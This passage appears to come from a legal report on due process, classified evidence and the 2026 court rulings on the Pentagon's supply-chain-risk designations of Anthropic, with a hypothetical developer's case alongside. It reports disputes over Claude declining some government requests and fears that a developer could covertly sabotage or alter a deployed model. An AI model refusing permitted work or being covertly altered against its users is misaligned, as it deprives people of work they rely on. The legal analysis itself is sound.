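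The Pentagon identified no classified intelligence behind WuXi's listing, so the company could point out each mistake. If the report had been secret, the judge might have had to notice the confusion about 5.32% without help. The main objection to secret evidence is that even a careful judge may miss errors the affected company would catch. Justice Gorsuch raised a similar concern in the 2025 TikTok case, welcoming the Supreme Court's decision not to consider classified material that the company could not see. Officials may also keep evidence secret longer than necessary. In the 2010 terrorism case, the State Department declassified more of its evidence on the day the group's opening brief was due, and again about two weeks before the group's final brief.

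The government replies that a document can look harmless to a judge but reveal to a foreign intelligence service how the United States got its information. A company with links to that service's government could pass the document on. Officials forced to choose between exposing a source and dropping a designation might leave a real danger in place. The D.C. Circuit has largely accepted this argument, and in *Ralls* it repeated that due process does not require disclosure of classified evidence.

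Some compromises let a party respond to secret evidence without seeing all of it, though US courts do not require them consistently. A judge can ask for an unclassified summary or allow a lawyer with a security clearance to read the evidence without telling the client what it contains. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court in California held that officials should have considered both options before freezing a charity's assets. In some British cases, a cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party, but generally cannot discuss the case with that party afterwards. These arrangements catch some mistakes, but a lawyer who cannot ask the client about the evidence may miss an innocent explanation.

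### Classified AI tests and trade secrets

Suppose the Secretary classifies both test reports on Larkfield's model because they describe how to attack a grid controller. Larkfield might then never learn that the second report exists. The judge could read it, but might not understand that a line about an enabled "output classifier" means the misuse filter was on.

Larkfield should ask for facts about the tests that would not reveal the method of attack, such as the model version, whether the filter was on, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded. It should also ask the judge to let a cleared engineer read the reports alongside a cleared lawyer, since a lawyer alone may not be able to tell whether a test was sound. Clearances can take months, so a developer should find people who already have them before it needs them.

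The Secretary also has a reason to prepare an unclassified summary. If the whole explanation is secret, the government's lawyers cannot offer a public substitute in court. The case then depends on whether the judge finds the secret explanation convincing after reading technical material without Larkfield's help.

Some of the evidence may be Larkfield's own trade secrets, such as the design of its filter. Larkfield already knows them, but they could lose their value if the government filed them publicly. Larkfield should mark them as confidential when it hands them over and ask the court to seal them. It also needs to see how officials interpreted them, because officials can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate document.

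Evidence is harder to handle if the Secretary relies on a competitor's confidential tests to show that Larkfield's model is unusually dangerous. Under *Ralls*, national security justifies withholding only classified information, so the government could not refuse disclosure merely because the tests were commercially sensitive. A judge would probably let Larkfield's outside lawyers and experts see the tests, but not its employees.

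### Which developers can claim the right

An American developer can claim due process even if foreigners own it, as Ralls did. Anthropic, also an American company, challenged the designations against it on due process grounds.

A foreign developer needs property or a presence in the United States to claim due process. The National Council had an office in Washington's National Press Building and claimed an interest in a small bank account. The People's Mojahedin had no presence of its own, but Judge Sentelle held that it shared the Council's because the government had insisted that the two groups were one organization. Hesai sued together with its American subsidiary, Hesai Inc. A foreign developer with an American subsidiary should also sue jointly if the order affects both companies.

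A foreign laboratory that only posts its weights online for Americans to download is in a much weaker position. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. The laboratory might still argue that officials misread the evidence, because that claim rests on the Administrative Procedure Act rather than the Constitution. An American cloud company that hosts the laboratory's model could claim due process for itself if the order took its property or excluded it from government contracts.

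## Two courts on one AI developer: the Anthropic designations

Two federal courts disagreed about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in northern California set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, two to one. The Secretary of War had made both designations on the same day, after the same contract dispute. Differences in the statutes' wording explain part of the disagreement, but the judges also differed about the Constitution and how much explanation the Secretary had to give.

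### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the relationship. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

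In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

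On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement two days later.

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, and the department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government had never before publicly designated an American company under these laws, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon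 Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

### A four-page memorandum

Lin ruled without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. The government's whole explanation for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. He dated it 2 March, three days after the public announcements.

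Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two Anthropic executives answered in sworn statements that once Claude is running on the department's systems, the company cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before using.

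The government produced no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but in his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that live access was not the department's "true concern".

That left the possibility that Anthropic would secretly corrupt a future version. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could do the same. The government replied that Anthropic was different because the department no longer trusted it, in part due to its statements in the press.

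The government reasonably argues that a supplier with moral objections to its customer's work has a motive for sabotage that other suppliers lack. But Anthropic had stated its objections openly and offered to help the department leave, which a company planning secret sabotage would be unlikely to do. The department had also audited Anthropic's existing technology, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit found any wrongdoing.

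Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The Senate committee that proposed the law in 2010 had worried about counterfeit and malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Lin reasoned that if the government were right, officials could apply the label to any supplier they found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

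### Less intrusive measures and the wrong official

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to make a finding on less intrusive measures and to tell Congress which ones the department considered and why they would not have worked. Hegseth repeated the statute's sentence on the finding in his determination and in six identical letters to congressional committees, but he described no alternatives. Lin inferred that he had stated the conclusion without doing the analysis to support it.

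The obvious alternative was for the department to stop buying Claude. The government told Lin that this would not have dealt with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor to other suppliers. That might have been a good reason, but Michael had not given it in his memorandum. Lin added that the ordinary purchasing rules seem to provide ways to exclude a risky subcontractor.

The department also broke its own regulation, which requires a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead. He explained that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but did not say the department had amended the regulation. An intelligence official who was not bargaining with Anthropic might have been slower to treat a difficult negotiation as a security threat.

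The government argued that these lapses were harmless, partly because Hegseth was plainly committed to his decision. Lin answered that Hegseth had committed to it based on the information he had, and might have changed his mind with better information. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, which binds her, an agency's mistake is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result.

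### Signs of pretext

Judges seldom find pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one, because they normally accept an agency's account of its own reasons. In the leading case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting-rights law. The Supreme Court refused to accept this explanation because the evidence showed that he had decided to add the question first and then looked for another department to request it.

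Lin found several similar signs in Anthropic's case:

- Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael produced the reasons on the Monday, and Hegseth signed on the Tuesday.
- The earlier records, which covered several years of work with federal agencies, did not contain a single supply-chain concern about Anthropic.
- The government changed its explanation from live interference to corrupted updates.
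- On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
- Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive areas.

The government replied that an official may prefer a result before the formal process starts, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). Lin distinguished that case because the agency there had spent six weeks reconsidering the question.

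The email and the threat have a more innocent explanation than the one Lin gave. The department may have wanted Claude without the restrictions because it thought the restrictions made Claude dangerous, in which case either a new contract or a compulsory order would have removed the danger. But the government could not easily rely on this explanation, because it had told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said, and a new contract would not have removed that risk.

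### Speech, notice and the claims Anthropic lost

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for speaking on public matters. The company must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

The government argued that the case concerned a contract term and involved no speech. But Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company in his post of a "master class in arrogance". Lin also relied on the timing. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without raising a security concern, and Hegseth first threatened a designation after the newspapers reported the dispute.

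Judges give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because the measures reached far beyond the government's own contracts, and that Anthropic would win even if it applied. The government has some support from *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), a recent Ninth Circuit decision. A union lost its retaliation claim in that case because the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points issued with an executive order, which the President would have signed anyway. Lin distinguished that case because the hostile language about Anthropic was in the measures themselves.

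She followed the reasoning in *Hesai* on due process. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued, although a short exchange could have corrected the mistake about remote access. She found no emergency that justified skipping that exchange, because the department decides when to install any new version of Claude.

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors and asked Lin not to take the post announcing it literally. She treated the ban as a binding decision because Hegseth, as head of the department, had called it final and immediate and had never withdrawn it. Anthropic also had evidence that people believed the post. Law firms had advised clients that it might be best to reconsider their dealings with the company, and more than 100 business customers had asked about the government's measures.

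Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering all agencies to drop its products. It had cited four procurement statutes and Congress's control of spending only in passing, and a President who breaks a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It also lost some claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps, such as NASA, and every claim against a few that had done nothing. These defeats mattered little because Lin ruled that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they carried out the order, and barred them from continuing.

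### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in a way that affects how it works. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, so the manipulation must also be hostile or deceptive. It stressed in its opening brief that Hegseth had found no malicious code, hidden access or secret ties to a foreign adversary, according to MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026).

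Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected this argument. They took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", in a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and so controls how it works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, and that he called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk.

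The majority relied on three kinds of evidence. The first was Anthropic's own description of its methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had explained that the company trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Katsas used this account to show that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour before it is put to use, whereas Lin had used Kaplan's sworn evidence to show that the company cannot interfere with a model already in use.

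The second was that Claude had declined some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved these problems. Lin had considered one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. She saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic solved the problem.

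The third was a disagreement about an overseas military operation. Press reports that Anthropic filed in the case identified it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The D.C. Circuit thought the episode left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software supplier a question, and Amodei then assured the department that the company had no objection.

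None of this is evidence of sabotage, but on the majority's reading the government did not need any. Katsas concluded that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The government had also stopped claiming in this court that Anthropic could alter an installed model, but that mattered less than in California because section 4713 covers manipulation of a product's design as well as its operation.

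Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, in keeping with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She wrote that on the majority's view, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives an everyday example of the problem. An online software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government the use of its product, and so might count as a supply-chain risk. The government could answer that the Secretary must also find the measure necessary for national security, which would be hard to do over an unpaid bill.

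Henderson's reading seems better. Every supplier arranges the design of what it makes, so the majority's definition of the word excludes almost nobody. But the majority has some support in the text, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list, and "extract data" can describe something innocent.

### Alternatives, notice and motive in the second case

Section 4713 has the same requirement about less intrusive measures. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude. Anthropic argued that ending its contracts would have done less harm than labeling it a security threat. The majority replied that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the designation.

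Lin had given no weight to similar evidence, because Anthropic's growth came after she blocked the government's measures in March. The figure was somewhat more relevant in Washington, where the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. But it is weak evidence of what the ban on contractors would have done, since that ban was one of the measures Lin had blocked.

The statute normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation. The Secretary can postpone both if an "urgent national security interest" requires it, and Hegseth made that finding. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The majority accepted the urgency, noting that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic objected that the department had kept using Claude. The judges thought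 this use was limited. A department can also have good reason to stop new uses at once while it removes old ones gradually.

The majority added that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, decided five weeks earlier, in which the same court refused to presume that a hearing would have made no difference. The cases differ in that Anthropic had by then submitted its response, and the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). But that is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February, because by June the department had spent three months defending its decision in two courts and had strong reasons not to reverse itself.

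On free speech, the judges agreed that Anthropic had spoken on a protected subject and had been harmed, but they found that the harm came about because it refused a contract term. The department had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits.

### What the statutes explain

| | Judge Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
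|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The designation, the President's order to agencies and the ban on contractors | The designation and the June decision to keep it |
| Key statutory words | "adversary", "otherwise subvert" | "any person", "otherwise manipulate" |
| Main evidence | Michael's memorandum, the public posts, and Anthropic's undisputed account of its lack of access | Anthropic's account of its training, Claude's refusals, and the dispute over a military operation |
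| Deference | Considerable in principle, but the government had to give some basis for fearing sabotage | The Secretary may balance the risks of new technology |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth recited the finding but discussed no alternatives | A "clean break" was a reasonable choice |
| Notice and procedure | No urgency, and the errors might have affected the result | Urgency justified the delay, and earlier notice would not have changed the result |
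| Motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

The two courts disagreed on whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk because the statutes they applied are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but the majority read section 4713 as not requiring one. If each court had applied the other's statute, it might well have reached the other's conclusion on this point.

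Differences in the statutes' wording do not explain the judges' other disagreements. Both statutes have the same requirement on less intrusive measures, but Lin wanted to see that Hegseth had considered some, while the majority accepted a sensible reason for rejecting them. The judges also disagreed about speech and notice, even though the same Constitution applies in both courts.

Part of that disagreement may come from the different actions each court reviewed. Lin reviewed the social-media posts, which contained the most hostile language, and a ban that the government admitted was illegal. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure that officials had since reconsidered. But the same Secretary signed both designations on the same day, so this difference cannot explain how one designation followed from Anthropic's speech and the other only from its bargaining position.

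The remaining difference is how the judges approached a military decision. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both treated uncertainty about the technology as a reason to let the Secretary decide. Lin agreed that AI models are opaque, but reasoned that this could not justify singling out one developer because every developer's models are opaque.

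The two rulings also differ as precedent. All challenges under section 4713 go to the D.C. Circuit, so its reading of the statute applies nationwide unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's ruling does not bind other judges. An official who wants to exclude a supplier over its usage restrictions would therefore be wise to rely on section 4713.

### The case for the government

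Supporters of the designation say that military commanders need to know that a tool will work. Testing cannot cover everything a soldier might ask, and a model may refuse a lawful request at a critical moment. Michael told the California court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its restrictions in December 2025, but only if the department phoned to request them in real time. An officer facing an incoming attack may not have time to call.

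Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, agrees with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, and he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system keeps control over lawful military uses. The acting attorney general also made a democratic argument in April, that control of military operations belongs to the President and the department, not to a technology company.

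These are good reasons for the department to buy a different model, and probably for keeping Claude out of work that other companies do for it. They do not justify requiring a firm that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude in its payroll office, as Hegseth's post did. They also do not rebut the retaliation complaint, because a commander's need for reliable software does not depend on what its maker says to newspapers.

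### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. It also says that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice rules, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due-process decisions, and that the judges ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

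The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A Trump-aligned think tank had already filed a brief supporting the government, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

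Full-court rehearings are rare, but this request has a better chance than most. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch, and predicts that it will rehear this case too. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November. Even if the court grants the request, the designation stays in force unless the judges suspend it.

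In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin has since made her order permanent. According to National Law Review, the government had taken no further step in that case by about mid-October. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, so the Ninth Circuit's docket is worth checking before relying on her ruling.

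### From a purchasing ban to an order against the whole business

Both courts reviewed decisions about what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, and the D.C. Circuit considered only whether Claude endangered the department's own systems. A customer can reject a product for reasons that would not justify banning it, so the September ruling would help the government less than it may seem to if the Secretary of Commerce stopped Larkfield from releasing its model to anyone.

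Officials came closest to restricting Anthropic's whole business with the ban on contractors, and the government admitted it had no authority for that ban. The government's lawyers also assured Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect. Larkfield could quote both statements to show that a power over government purchasing does not extend to private customers, but they would not help it against a statute that lets officials halt a release.

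A purchasing ban can still have effects well beyond its formal limits. Contractors cannot use Anthropic's products on a covered contract, but it is unclear whether that includes an accounting program that runs on Claude. Some may drop the company altogether to be safe. Newsmax reports that a section 4713 designation could extend to civilian agencies after a review. Anthropic told Lin that the combined measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

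Larkfield would start with a stronger free speech claim than Anthropic had, because the government could not ask for the leniency that judges give it as a customer. Larkfield would still have to separate its speech from its conduct. Anthropic criticized the department and refused its terms at the same time, so the D.C. Circuit could attribute the government's actions entirely to the refusal. Larkfield would have valuable evidence if a rival's model had also shut down the simulated power grid, but the rival had never criticized the Secretary and was allowed to release it. The government would then have to find a technical difference between the two models.

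Larkfield's misuse filter could also count against it if it sells to the Pentagon. The filter is its main defence against the Secretary of Commerce's claim that the model is too dangerous. But a filter that makes a model refuse requests is "manipulation" as the D.C. Circuit reads section 4713, so the Secretary of War could treat it as a supply-chain risk. A developer in this position might offer the military a separate version and write down exactly which requests it will refuse, so that no refusal comes as a surprise.

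The government would probably cite the September ruling to argue that it may act first and hear from Larkfield later. Larkfield could answer that section 4713 expressly allows such a delay and that the judges were reviewing a decision made as a war began. Larkfield could less easily use Lin's finding on less intrusive measures, because the invented law does not require the Secretary to consider any. It would have to rely instead on its *State Farm* argument that the Secretary ignored the filter.

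## Getting relief in time

Judge Lin set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic six months after the Pentagon made it. The Secretary's order against Larkfield lasts 90 days, so a ruling at that pace would come about three months after the order expired. Larkfield therefore has to ask for interim relief, which protects a company until the judge decides the case. This can be a stay, or a preliminary injunction, which bars officials from carrying out a measure while the case runs.

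### The four-part test

Judges apply almost the same test to both requests. They consider:

- whether the company is likely to win the case;
- whether it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, meaning harm that a later victory could not repair;
- whether a pause would harm the other side more than it would help the company; and
- what the public interest requires.

In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court explained that two of the factors courts weigh before granting temporary relief, harm to the opposing party and the public interest, merge when the government is the opponent, because the government is supposed to represent the public.

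Lost sales are often irreparable harm in a suit against the federal government, because a plaintiff can't recover damages in an ordinary suit under the Administrative Procedure Act. They rarely are in a private lawsuit, where a losing defendant can pay for them afterwards.

Officials usually cite security concerns when the judge weighs the harms. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won an order that made the Navy shut down its sonar during training whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. It accepted senior officers' evidence that crews needed realistic practice at finding submarines, and gave that need more weight than possible injury to an unknown number of animals. Chief Justice Roberts added that military interests do not always prevail.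 Still, a company with the better legal argument can lose at this stage.

### The California injunction of 26 March

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March 2026. Judge Lin held a scheduling conference the next day and ruled 17 days after the filing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* found that Anthropic would probably win its free speech, due process and statutory claims.

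The judge treated the constitutional violations as irreparable harm in themselves, and Anthropic also had specific evidence of lost business. Three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed just before closing. Three contractors had ended their contracts or received government instructions to do so. The government did not dispute that Anthropic could never recover its losses.

The government argued that a hostile supplier might sabotage a military system. Lin answered that her order did not require the military to use Claude. The same court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the announcements, and left the department free to switch suppliers by lawful means. That made the government's claimed harm hard to find, which also explains why Lin set the bond, a deposit that covers the other side's losses if an injunction turns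 out to be wrong, at only $100.

Lin delayed the order for seven days so the government could seek an emergency stay. It took effect on 2 April, and the government appealed the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### The refusal of 8 April

Six days later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The three judges called the legal issues "novel and difficult" and did not say which side was likely to win. They decided the request on the balance of harms alone.

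They conceded that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses even if it won. But they treated that harm as mainly financial. They reasoned that a hearing would be valuable to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts, and that the company had not shown that it had stopped speaking out during the case. They also quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected and had told employees that the public saw the company as heroes.

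The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI technology during a war. They said a stay would force the department to keep dealing with a supplier it did not want.

That last point is weaker for the department's own purchases than for its contractors' work. The department could have stopped buying Claude without a designation, as Lin's order expressly allowed. But a stay would have let contractors keep using Claude on military projects unless the department found another way to stop them. Anthropic had a fair reply, that the department was itself requiring it to supply Claude for up to six more months. The judges could also have paid more attention to the former military and security officials who supported Anthropic. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA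 Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026) notes that the court's view of the military's interest contradicted theirs.

Under the two rulings, customers could use Claude for commercial work and at the 17 agencies covered by Lin's order, but not on covered military systems. Kilpatrick advised clients to make no permanent decisions and to track where they used Claude in military contracts.

The government also argued that section 4713's review provision gives the court no power to grant a stay. The judges did not decide that question, so the next company designated under section 4713 may have to defeat that argument before it can get a stay.

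### What the fast schedule gave Anthropic

In return, the court agreed to hear the case quickly. Anthropic's main brief was due in two weeks, and the argument was on 19 May, 41 days after the refusal. The judges also told both sides which issues to address, including whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. This was a useful warning because the final ruling depended heavily on Anthropic's control over Claude's training.

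The D.C. Circuit heard the case quickly but did not rule until 25 September, 170 days after the refusal. According to the court's docket, the judges asked for more briefs two days after the argument, and both sides requested an extra week to write them. In June Anthropic asked to add its challenge to the department's decision to keep the designation, and the briefs on that continued until 3 August. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department had been removing Claude from its systems in the meantime.

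Courts can grant interim relief despite a security label. In August, Chief Judge Boasberg blocked WuXi's listing about two months after the Pentagon announced it. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that he found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. A company that can prove clear factual errors at the start therefore has a better chance of interim relief than one whose case depends on a disputed reading of the statute.

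### How long a first ruling takes

| Case | Government act | Lawsuit | First ruling on the merits | Days from act to ruling | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 16 September 2008 | 21 November 2011 | 15 June 2015 | 2,463 | Shareholders, but with no damages |
| MetLife | 18 December 2014 | 13 January 2015 | 30 March 2016 | 468 | MetLife |
| Hesai | 31 January 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 11 July 2025 | 527 | Pentagon |
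| Anthropic, California | 27 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 27 August 2026 | 181 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | 3 March 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 206 | Pentagon |

The AIG figure is high partly because Starr waited three years to sue, which a claimant can do if it wants only money. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief* relays a press report that government lawyers had concluded they could not defend Hesai's first listing. The Pentagon then relisted the company while the case was under way, so the judge ruled on the newer decision. Hesai won on appeal 930 days after its first listing.

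An AI emergency order could be much shorter than the cases in the table. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The FRONTIER Act would allow 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, with renewals. The fastest case in the table took twice as long as a 90-day order. Only the Title II procedure for failing financial companies, which has a 24-hour limit, takes less time than any of these orders would last.

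Suppose the suspension costs Larkfield $40 million a month, and Larkfield sues three days after the Secretary's order. If the judge grants an injunction as quickly as Lin did, the suspension ends on day 20 and costs Larkfield about $27 million. Without an injunction, it runs the full 90 days and costs $120 million. A final ruling at the pace of the California case would arrive on day 174, which is 84 days after the suspension ends.

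### When a court can review an expired order

Federal judges decide only live disputes, so they normally dismiss a case as moot once nothing they order could help the challenger. In October 2017 the Supreme Court ended a challenge to a 90-day travel ban because the ban had expired. The President had already issued a replacement, so the challengers had to attack that instead.

Larkfield could use an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". It would have to show that the order was too short for a court to finish reviewing, and that Larkfield could reasonably expect to face the same action again. The first requirement should be easy to meet, because the Supreme Court held in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) that even two years was too short. The risk of repetition is harder to show. A renewed order is strong evidence of it, as with the Campbell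 coal plant, whose expired order the department had renewed several times before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Larkfield would have much less evidence if the Secretary had suspended one model once and Larkfield had since retired it.

Officials who withdraw an order early to avoid a ruling face a stricter test, because they must show that the government's conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue, because the promise did not rule out listing him again if he acted in similar ways. In Anthropic's case, the government said it had no present plan to enforce the ban on contractors but would not agree to an order barring enforcement, so Lin granted one.

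Some effects also outlast the order. If the government still holds a copy of Larkfield's weights on day 91, the case is not moot, because a judge can still order officials to return or delete the copy.

### Vacatur, or sending the decision back

A company that wins under the Administrative Procedure Act normally gets vacatur, a court order that cancels the agency's decision. The judge can instead order remand without vacatur, which sends the decision back to the agency to fix but leaves it in force in the meantime. Judges weigh how serious the agency's errors are against how much disruption vacatur would cause, especially if the agency might soon reach the same result lawfully. In one air-pollution case, the Ninth Circuit left a flawed decision in place because vacatur would have stopped work on a power plant and could have led to blackouts.

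The D.C. Circuit left Hesai on the Pentagon's list because the company had shown only a procedural error (Clough, 2026, *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*). The government wanted the section 3252 designation left in place too, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused because the Pentagon had violated the substance of the statute as well as its procedures. The government also could not point to any harm from the March injunction, which had been in effect for more than five months. An early injunction can therefore also help a company at the end of the case, because it tests the government's predictions of harm.

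Remand without vacatur can drag on. After the D.C. Circuit sent the People's Mojahedin's terrorist designation back in July 2010, the State Department still hadn't decided almost two years later, when the court gave it a four-month deadline. A company that cannot get vacatur should immediately ask the judge for a deadline, though for Larkfield even a 90-day remand would amount to losing.

The government could reasonably argue that the suspension should stay in place while the Secretary addresses the misuse filter, but it would have a weak argument for keeping the weights if the statute doesn't authorize taking them.

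### How *Trump v. CASA* limits injunctions

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about nationwide injunctions against an order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal judges probably have no power to protect everyone from a policy when only some people have sued. Justice Barrett reasoned that Congress gave the courts only the kinds of remedy that English courts used in 1789, which protected the parties to a case. An injunction may still go as far as necessary to give those parties complete relief, even if others also benefit.

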